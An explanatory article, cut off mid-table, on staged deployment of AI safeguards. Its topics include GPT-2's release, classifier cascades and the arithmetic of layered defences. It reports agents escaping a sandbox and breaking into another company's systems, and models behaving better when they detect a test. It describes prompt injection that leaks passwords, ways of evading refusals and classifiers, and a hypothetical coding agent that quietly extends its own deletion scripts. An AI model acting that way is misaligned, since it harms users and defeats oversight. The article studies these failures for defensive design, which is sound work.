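# Deploying AI safeguards in stages and adjusting them to live behaviour

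## What it means to deploy safeguards in stages

AI companies often release a new system to a small group first, watch how it behaves, and change its safeguards before letting more people in. This is called staged deployment. Each release goes to a larger or less restricted group, with a decision before each step. Companies do this because real users think of uses that the tests before release didn't cover.

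A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others work outside it, such as limits on who may use the system, or a classifier, which is a model that labels requests or outputs as allowed or not. A stage is one step in widening access, defined by a group of users and the restrictions that apply to them. A gate is the decision to move the system to the next stage, together with the stated evidence for it. Much of that evidence comes from live behaviour, which is what the system and its users do in real use rather than in tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a sequence in which the company tests a model in sealed-off environments, then lets its own employees use it for practical work, then offers it to outsiders, and requires a safety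 review before each advance.

### Staging access and staging safeguards

A developer can stage access to a model, releasing the same model to 500 people, then 10,000, then everyone. A developer can also stage the safeguards, for example by releasing the model to everyone on the first day under strict rules, then relaxing or adding to those rules over the following months. The two are easy to confuse because a single launch can do both.

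*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged access to generative models, in which the developer releases a system in steps over a set period and uses the time between steps to watch for malicious users and study potential harms. The paper gives no standard interval between steps, but notes that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an OpenAI tool that is a good example of how safeguards can be staged. The tool takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Staff can rewrite the policy without retraining the tool, whereas a conventional classifier learns its policy from thousands of labelled examples and usually has to be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI often launches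 a new model under stricter policies, with more computing power for applying them, and adjusts the policies as it learns from real use. But reasoning over a policy takes more time and computation than running a classifier, and a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks.

The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a developer doubles the number of users and relaxes an approval rule in the same week, and the share of harmful sessions triples. Either change could be the cause, so the developer cannot tell which one to undo. The two kinds of change overlap, though, because a limit on who may use a system is itself a safeguard. Opening the system to the public removes that protection, and the developer has to consider what should replace it.

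Both kinds of staging also require the developer to keep control of the model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Weights are the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run and modify a copy of the model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. After that, Stability AI could adjust the safeguards on its own service but not on the copies.

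### The cycle, and a coding agent

Staged deployment repeats four steps. First, the developer releases the system to a group of users under stated safeguards. It then observes live behaviour through logs, user reports and flagged actions. At a decision point, or gate, it decides whether to widen access, keep it as it is or withdraw it. Finally, it changes the safeguards, the model or the group of users, and observes again.

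OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full cycle of staged deployment, involving a model for long-running tasks that a limited number of staff were using. Live use revealed failures that the existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. This is the company's account of its own success.

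Suppose a developer builds a coding agent, an AI system that reads a user's code, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. The developer releases it to 500 of its staff, then to 10,000 users at partner companies, then to 1 million members of the public. Each person runs 20 sessions a week, so the three stages produce 10,000, 200,000 and 20 million sessions a week. If, in one session in 200,000, the agent deletes files that the user never asked it to touch, the staff would encounter this fault about once in 20 weeks, the partners about once a week and the public about 100 times a week.

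During the staff stage, the agent must ask permission before it deletes a file or contacts another machine. After some weeks, the developer sees in the logs that staff approve nearly every request to download a standard software package, and that the agent twice asked to delete a folder outside the project it was working on. At the gate, the developer loosens one safeguard by dropping the permission rule for downloads from a known list, tightens another by blocking all deletions outside the project, and widens access by admitting the partners. It could instead have changed the two rules without admitting anyone new, and would then have learned more about the rules.

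### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it produced coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the full model for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and it published a much smaller version instead. In a May update, the company adopted the term "staged release" for releasing a family of models gradually, with time after each step to assess the models and their effects.

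| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI's posts of February and May gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. Its later posts give the figures in the table.)

The intervals between releases gave researchers time to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said in November that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.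 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, could change its plan to publish the full model. This was an early form of a gate, a condition for moving to the next stage, but OpenAI didn't specify what evidence would stop the release. The same post estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. By November, OpenAI's own detector had reached about 95%, and OpenAI released the full model. This broke no rule, because OpenAI had never made detection a condition of release.

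By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that staging the release was not particularly useful for work so easy to copy, though it might set a precedent. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of the model, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

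OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages that differed in model size, and anyone could download and keep each version. By 2023 the stages differed in who had access. That year OpenAI said that it releases new systems gradually to "a steadily broadening group of people" and improves them from what it learns. It argued that it could learn only so much in a laboratory because nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse a system. It offered its strongest models through its own services, which let it watch for misuse and act on it. OpenAI lacked that control with GPT-2, and without it a developer can learn from one stage but can hardly correct anything it has already released.

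The idea became a stated doctrine in 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* listed learning from "iterative deployment" among the company's core principles. Iterative deployment means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and refining the safety measures accordingly. The case for it assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, is one point in a series of gradually better systems, so developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

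### The dispute over GPT-2

In the 2025 document, OpenAI also wrote that it once expected AGI to arrive as a discontinuous jump. On that view, a developer can practise for the jump only by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a blunter version that calls the caution "disproportionate", so OpenAI seems to have edited the passage at some point.

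Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and whose name is on both the February and the May 2019 posts, objected to the company's retelling. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported his view that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, exactly as iterative deployment requires. He said none of the caution came from expecting a sudden jump. He worried that the retelling set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and a company keeps shipping unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, so its position here is taken from the document itself.

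Brundage is mostly right about 2019. The February post gives misuse as its reason and does not mention a leap to AGI. The factors OpenAI listed in May were practical, such as how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size and how soon others would replicate it. But the plan was less tidy than he remembers, because OpenAI moved to staged release only in May, as MIT Technology Review reported at the time. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy publicly in six months. OpenAI's talk of practice also has some basis. Jack Clark, its policy director in 2019, told the magazine that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research on the way to AGI, and that OpenAI was generating them. The 2025 retelling conflates practising for AGI with believing that it will arrive suddenly, though one can do the first without the second.

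The burden of proof is harder to settle. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it may confine some future systems to trusted users or constrained environments. Those passages count against Brundage's reading, and he praised most of the document. Still, a developer that learns by releasing systems needs a way to decide against a release. thezvi argues that iterative deployment is good only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop.

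Two other critics whom Nolan interviewed objected to iterative deployment itself. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that it works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. OpenAI partly concedes this when it calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. His objection is strong for rare, severe harms but weak for small, frequent ones, because a first stage of 500 people limits how often a fault can occur without limiting how much damage it does the first time.

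### Three ways a system changes its behaviour

Learning from live behaviour assumes that a system's behaviour at one stage helps predict its behaviour at the next. How well it does so depends on why the behaviour changes, which can be for three different reasons.

One is situational variation, in which the system acts differently because its circumstances differ, while its weights and instructions stay the same. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" in 2019 because it took on the style and content of whatever text a user gave it. The coding agent may never delete a stray file in the staff's tidy projects but delete one in a partner's disordered project, because the staff never put it in that situation. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it is an awkward case of situational variation, because the test is then a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

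In an update, by contrast, somebody retrains the system or edits its instructions, usually the developer. OpenAI said in 2023 that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it. Outsiders who have the weights can also update a system, as the Middlebury team did with GPT-2. Evidence about the old version then applies only partly to the new one. But a developer's update has a known date and author, and the developer can require it to pass checks before release.

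In self-alteration, a system changes its behaviour without an update from the developer, because it keeps a memory between sessions and changes its own tools or instructions as it works. Suppose the coding agent can save notes about a project and write small scripts for later use. In its first week it writes a script that clears temporary files. In its third week it extends the script to clear anything older than a month, and notes that this user dislikes requests for permission. The developer has released nothing and the weights are the same, yet the agent now does things it would not have done two weeks earlier. The change passed through no gate because nobody submitted it for review. Across a million users, the agent could drift in many directions at once. OpenAI also considers future systems that might replicate themselves or "adapt their objectives", and says that people must remain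 able to intervene and switch capabilities off.

A developer can partly tell these causes apart by replaying an old situation to the system with its current weights, notes and scripts. If the cause was situational variation, the system should do roughly what it did before, allowing for chance. If it does something else, the developer can check the release log for any changes they made. If it shows no changes, they can look for the cause in the saved notes and scripts.

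According to contingency theory, a long-established school in the study of organisations, no structure is best everywhere, and an organisation's performance depends on how well its structure matches its circumstances. Adjusting safeguards to live behaviour applies the same idea to AI systems. This raises the question of whether feedback can keep safeguards matched to a system that changes itself between observations.

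## Choosing safeguards for a given system and user group

A developer has to choose its first safeguards before it has any live behaviour to learn from, so it works from a list of things that could go wrong. In *How to deploy AI safely*, Yonatan Zunger, a security executive at Microsoft, recommends a written plan for each one. He says a plan can be to change the design, add a second component that compensates if the first fails, or detect a failure and respond in time. He counts a system's users as part of it, because a change in one component often solves a problem in another.

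For the coding agent, the list starts with who could be hurt: the user, whose files the agent can delete; the user's employer, whose private code it can read; and strangers, whose computers somebody might attack with its help. The developer then traces how each harm could happen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, separates harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model, meaning one that takes harmful actions on its own. The cause determines which safeguards can help. Checking customers' identities may deter a criminal, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting an honest customer's files. Confining the agent to one folder protects the honest customer, though a criminal can still have it write malware there.

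Some harms involve both a malicious person and misbehaviour by the model. For example, an outsider can hide instructions in a file that the agent reads, and the agent may then send the user's passwords to that outsider. OpenAI groups these attacks with misbehaviour by the model, which is sensible because the user is innocent and the safeguard has to act on the agent.

The list also depends on the user group. A company knows its 500 staff, and few of them will attempt a crime, but they may connect the agent to internal messages and unreleased code. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, lists what OpenAI guards against when its own staff use a model, including data leaks and attempts to get around security limits. If a million members of the public use the agent, some will certainly try to misuse it.

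### The main classes of safeguard

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to stay within their instructions. This training applies in every session and needs no extra software. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that it changes a model's behaviour without removing its capabilities. Users can get round a refusal by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the original training. Training harder against these tricks can make a model refuse legitimate medical questions.

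Classifiers check requests and outputs from outside the model. A general language model can do the checking. Like OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, it is easy to adjust but costs more per check than a purpose-trained classifier. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, costs even less, but developers usually have to retrain it for each new model. People can evade classifiers by spreading a harmful task over several innocent-looking requests or accounts.

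The classifier burdens users mainly through false positives, which are harmless sessions that it flags. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the coding agent's 20 million weekly public sessions is an attempt to build malware, and that the classifier catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions. Each week it flags 180 real attempts and about 20,000 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the developer would need 42 full-time reviewers to check them all.

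Limits on tools and permissions restrict what an agent can do, whatever the model outputs. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files and networks, or cap how long it works unsupervised. These limits make the agent less useful. Without internet access, for example, it cannot look things up online. They also do not prevent harm that the agent can do with the permissions it keeps.

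Vetting controls who can use a system. Identity checks make users traceable and make it harder for banned users to return. A developer can also relax other safeguards for people it trusts, such as medical researchers who study pathogens. Vetting takes users' time and reduces their privacy, and it does not prevent mistakes by the model. OpenAI suggests measuring its effectiveness by how many accounts hired testers can open without detection.

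Human approval of risky actions can stop a harm that no rule covers, provided the person understands the request and has time to refuse it. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that requiring "human oversight", a term in the EU AI Act, could put vague and inconsistent ideas of oversight into rules. Such rules make it hard to tell whether an approval step works. OpenAI's framework suggests a more demanding test, in which studies show that users with the right expertise reliably understand a warning and act on it before significant harm occurs.

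Frequent requests would probably fail that test. If a user ran 20 sessions a week and the coding agent asked permission for 15 commands in each, the user would face 300 requests a week, and few people would read them all. Zunger advises against a human check at every stage and would bring in experienced people only where their judgement matters.

Monitoring with enforcement means watching use as it happens and then blocking, banning or shutting down. Enforcement matters because attackers can try again. If a classifier catches 90% of attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer bans people the second time they are caught, that chance falls to 19%, as long as they cannot open a new account. OpenAI argues that monitors for long tasks also have to judge what a whole sequence of actions is leading to, because each action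 can look acceptable by itself.

Monitoring can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the figure at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. The effectiveness of monitoring also depends on how quickly the developer responds to alerts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

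That replay was a favourable test because OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like. An escape in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service, the live system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day, but too slow to stop the coding agent from deleting a folder, which it can do in a second.

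### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a standard order of preference called the hierarchy of controls. They first try to remove the hazard or replace it with something less dangerous. If they cannot, they put a technical barrier between the hazard and people. They rely on procedures, such as training and warning signs, only for the risk that remains. For example, a workshop might order its plastic sheets ready-cut so that it doesn't need a saw. If it does need one, it could fit a guard to the saw, and as a last resort train its staff to keep their hands clear. Training comes last because staff can still make mistakes when they are tired, whereas removing the saw removes the danger.

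Developers can often limit an agent's actions by removing a capability before they build safeguards around it. For example, they should ask whether the agent needs to delete files before building a classifier for bad deletions. This approach works poorly for knowledge. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that much of the same biology helps people make vaccines. A model may also infer the missing material from the data that remains, and a user can paste it into a request.

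Refusal training works more like a procedure than like removing the hazard, because it depends on the model following a rule every time. It is easy to put in the wrong place in the order of safeguards because it happens inside the model, but the model still has the ability. Zunger suggests imagining a room full of well-meaning, inexperienced new hires in place of the AI. A sensible manager would not give them the payroll password and then rely on telling them not to use it.

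The word "guardrails" blurs this difference. A guardrail in a factory is a physical barrier, but people use the word for any kind of AI safeguard, including a trained refusal. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York has published a white paper on the word's growing use in discussions of AI risk.

The hierarchy also assumes a passive hazard, such as a saw, which does not look for a way around its guard. But OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, and the company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It now has its strongest models continually attack the company's barriers. A developer therefore has to test a technical barrier against the model it is meant to contain, and again when the model improves.

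When a rule is simple, such as "no deletions outside this folder", conventional software is a better barrier than a second AI model because engineers can inspect all of its code. Developers need a classifier or a person for rules that conventional software cannot enforce, such as "no deletions that the user would regret".

### When safeguards are sufficient

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards at deployment, but only nine give conditions for halting a deployment.

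OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an explicit method for matching safeguards to risks. The company identifies the plausible ways in which a deployment could lead to severe harm, assigns safeguards to each, and chooses a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. For every route to harm through misuse, it has to establish at least one of three claims:

- users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model
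- monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale
- the people with access will not misuse it.

There are five possible claims for a misaligned model: it cannot carry out the harm by itself, it reliably acts on human values, it reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out, oversight will catch it, or its permissions give it no means to act.

OpenAI staff describe the evidence, its limitations and the remaining risk in a report to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk, though the board can reverse the decision.

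OpenAI's test throughout is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not say what probability of such harm would be low enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new framework clearly better than its predecessor, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is largely right. Nobody has the data to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe reliably, but OpenAI could publish the pass mark for each safeguard before it runs the tests. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the mark after seeing the results.

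The safeguards a system needs can also depend on what competitors do. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers smaller disasters, those that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of harm and adds "appropriate safety margins", but does not say how large they are. It does commit to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. This is useful for staged deployment because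 staff then know which observations in live use should make them reconsider.

The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place, but sets no standard of its own. Analysts compare the system with and without its safeguards, combining test results on how much effort it takes to defeat them with expert judgements of how many people would make that effort. They then vary each assumption to see which one affects the estimate most. This method is closer to a measurable standard than "sufficiently minimize", though someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

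Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be in force, as OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version by November. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the governance framework, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes a framework to codify the company's new practices as still in progress.

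The delay matters because version 2 describes safeguards only for "High" capability, the lower of its two danger levels. For "Critical" capability, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. By 18 August it had paused much of its work on Astra and allowed some to continue under stricter isolation and monitoring. OpenAI described those measures in a blog post but did not say whether they met a Critical standard.

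### Safeguards for the coding agent

The coding agent's likely harms are far less severe than those in either of OpenAI's frameworks, so the developer has to set its own standard, but it can use the same matching. Suppose the developer is preparing for the public release and keeps the two rules it changed after the staff stage.

| Harm | Chosen safeguard | Cost to ordinary users | Risk left over |
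|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes files that the user never asked it to touch | The operating system blocks deletions outside the project folder and keeps a copy of every deleted file for 30 days | Users tidy other folders by hand and lose some disk space | The agent can still damage a database that the project connects to |
| The agent sends passwords or private code to an outsider | The agent cannot read stored passwords and must ask before it contacts any site that is not on a known list | Users approve new sites and log in to services themselves | The agent can leak code through a site on the list |
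| A user has the agent write software to attack other people's computers | Refusal training, a classifier on requests and code, and a ban after two confirmed attempts | Some security students and professionals get refusals | Attackers split the work into harmless-looking pieces or open new accounts |
| The agent breaks a company's website by releasing faulty code | The user must approve each release after seeing a short list of changes | A few interruptions a week | Users approve releases without reading the list |

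The developer can use technical limits against the first two harms because the agent rarely needs the actions that cause them. It cannot do the same for attack software, because the product is meant to write code, and code that attacks a system can look just like code that tests its defences. Releasing code is also part of the agent's job, but only the user knows whether they want a particular release, so the developer leaves that decision to them.

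The developer would choose differently for other user groups. For a vetted team of security professionals, it could turn off the malware classifier, because it would mostly flag their ordinary work, and watch their accounts more closely for signs of theft or misuse. For its own staff, it might keep the classifier loose but shorten the list of permitted sites, because staff projects contain unreleased code.

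## Combining safeguards so that one failure is not enough

Every safeguard in the coding agent's plan leaves some risk. The usual answer, which engineers call defence in depth, is to use several safeguards against the same harm, so that it happens only if all of them fail. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which borrows the idea from nuclear safety and cybersecurity, gives the example of a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft. The fall disengaged one mechanism, and a single event, the break-up of the aircraft, made two more useless.

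Defence in depth works only if the layers fail for different reasons. In the common Swiss cheese model, each layer is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the layers always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable layer can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different conditions from the other layers.

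### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose the coding agent has three layers against malware requests: refusal training, a classifier on requests and a classifier on the code it writes. Suppose also that each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts.

Reliability engineers call a failure of several components from one cause a common-cause failure. The nuclear industry led the work on such failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a cause that all the components share, and the rest to causes specific to that component. According to PTC's software documentation page *Beta Factor Model*, the model assumes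 that the shared cause makes every component in the group fail whenever it occurs.

Suppose each layer's miss rate, q, is 0.1, and the fraction of its misses that have the shared cause, β, is also 0.1.

- All three layers miss through the shared cause with probability βq = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- Each layer misses for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)q = 0.09, and all three do so at once with probability 0.09³ ≈ 0.0007.
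- The total is βq + [(1 − β)q]³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.1%.

That is eleven times the rate expected if the safeguards failed independently. With 200 malware attempts a week among the agent's public users, about two a week would get through instead of one every five weeks.

Nearly all of the total comes from βq, which stays the same however many layers the developer adds. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only from 1.07% to 1.01%, while keeping three layers and halving the shared fraction would lower it to 0.59%. The model is crude, since a real cause might defeat two layers but not the third, but it shows why a developer should look for a different kind of layer before adding another of the same kind.

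### The cost in false positives

If any layer can block a session, each added layer can add false positives. Three independent layers that each flag 1% of harmless sessions together flag 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%. On the agent's 20 million weekly sessions, that is about 594,000 false positives, compared with 200,000 for one layer. The total is lower if the layers tend to flag the same harmless sessions.

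The false-positive rate of combined safeguards can also be higher than measurements of each safeguard alone suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, built a stack of seven safeguards around an open model. They predicted from individual measurements that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. Layers that run in sequence can change the next layer's input, so a developer has to measure false positives on the assembled system.

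A developer could instead block only when at least two of the three layers raise a flag. If the layers' errors were independent, this rule would cut false positives to about 0.03% but raise misses from 0.1% to 2.8%.

### Cascades

A cascade also requires two checks to agree before it blocks a session, and it saves computing power. The first check uses little computing power and screens everything, and a second check, which uses more, runs only on what the first flags. Suppose the first check flags 98% of harmful attempts and 10% of harmless sessions, and the second confirms 95% of the harmful attempts and 1% of the harmless sessions that reach it. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 93% of harmful attempts and blocks 0.1% of harmless sessions, while the second check runs on about a tenth of the traffic.

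A cascade saves compute by running the more demanding check only on what the first check flags, but this removes redundancy. If the first check misses an attempt, the second never runs on it, so a cascade counts as one layer of defence, however many models it contains. Developers therefore set a low threshold for flagging in the first check.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published results for two generations of classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with, and used a language model to turn it into example conversations. They then trained two classifiers on those conversations.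 One reads the user's request, and the other reads the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To cover a new danger, staff can change the list and generate new examples.

About 183 outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more searching a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single way round the safeguards that works on nearly all questions in a field. None found one that produced detailed enough answers to all ten test questions, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. However, the long human test was done on the prototype, not on this version with the tolerable refusal rate.

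Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer of the prototype added. On a sample of the testers' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, 2% with the request classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The response classifier therefore stopped three quarters of what the request classifier had let through, which is a better measure of its value as a second layer than its accuracy alone. One apparent universal jailbreak was actually a fault in the serving software, which kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. A fault like that can defeat every classifier that depends on the same software.

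The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the request because some responses look harmless on their own. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. The researchers then added a first-stage classifier that used about a third as much compute as the exchange classifier and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. In the final design, a probe on the guarded model screens the traffic and passes about 5.5% to an external classifier, and the verdict combines both scores in nearly equal parts.

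| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large, though much of the cascade's share came from a newer second-stage classifier and better engineering. The other gains are less certain. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured in shadow mode over a month of traffic, with the 0.38% of 2025. But it also reports a rate of 0.073% for the older design, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The lowest weakness rate is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, testers would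 have found about four, so luck could explain much of the difference. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A low average refusal rate can also hide much higher rates for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that in 2026 the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first reacted to "What is protein?"

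### What two layers on the same model share

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the kinds of safeguard layers a coding agent needs. The test set contained 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the bad actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the bad actions, and Yang measured 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% should both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. In the beta-factor model, a shared cause would account for nearly half of each judge's misses, far more than the one in ten assumed above.

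Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula that does not assume an all-or-nothing cause. If two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same inputs, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

With no correlation, only the multiplication remains. Yang's two judges fit the formula with a correlation of about 0.43.

Two classifiers built from the same model share its pre-training data and have much the same gaps in knowledge. They read the same text, which an attacker may have written, and a bad update to the underlying model can weaken both at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one kind of model writes software, defends it and tests it. A flaw that the model fails to recognise can then pass through all three stages. Developers of coding agents come close to this if they use a copy of the agent to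 review the agent's commands.

Choosing the second judge from another company may not help much. In Yang's tests, the misses of a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek overlapped with those of the other companies' judges about as much as misses overlapped among judges from a single company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

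Combining safeguards that work in different ways seems to help more than combining safeguards from different suppliers. In Anthropic's tests, the probe and an external classifier ranked suspicious conversations less similarly than two external classifiers did, and combining them gave better protection, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. But a probe still depends on the guarded model, whereas a file permission set by the operating system is independent of it, and no wording in a request can change that permission.

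Layers that fail independently still need to be good at catching bad actions. Yang's rules missed 53% of bad actions in a set about cloud services, a subject they were not written for. On another team's set of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of paired rules and judges were only about halfway to independent. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the layers, and someone who knows fixed rules can write actions that evade them.

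Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some harmful requests are harder to catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the difficulty of the request accounted for 71% of the correlation among the safeguards in their seven-layer stack, excluding one strong classifier. That classifier cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% in the main test, while five of the other six layers made no clear difference. The stack therefore had little more than one effective layer, and even that classifier let through 19% of attacks when the attack method changed.

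### Which component decides what, and when

Layers also have to act at the right time and pass on their information. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) propose assigning each safety decision to one component, at the moment the system has to commit to it. Their design is for small language models that answer single questions, sometimes using stored documents.

| Decision | When | How the system makes it |
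|---|---|---|
| Admission: may the request enter? | On arrival | Lists of harmless and harmful patterns, and a classifier for manipulation |
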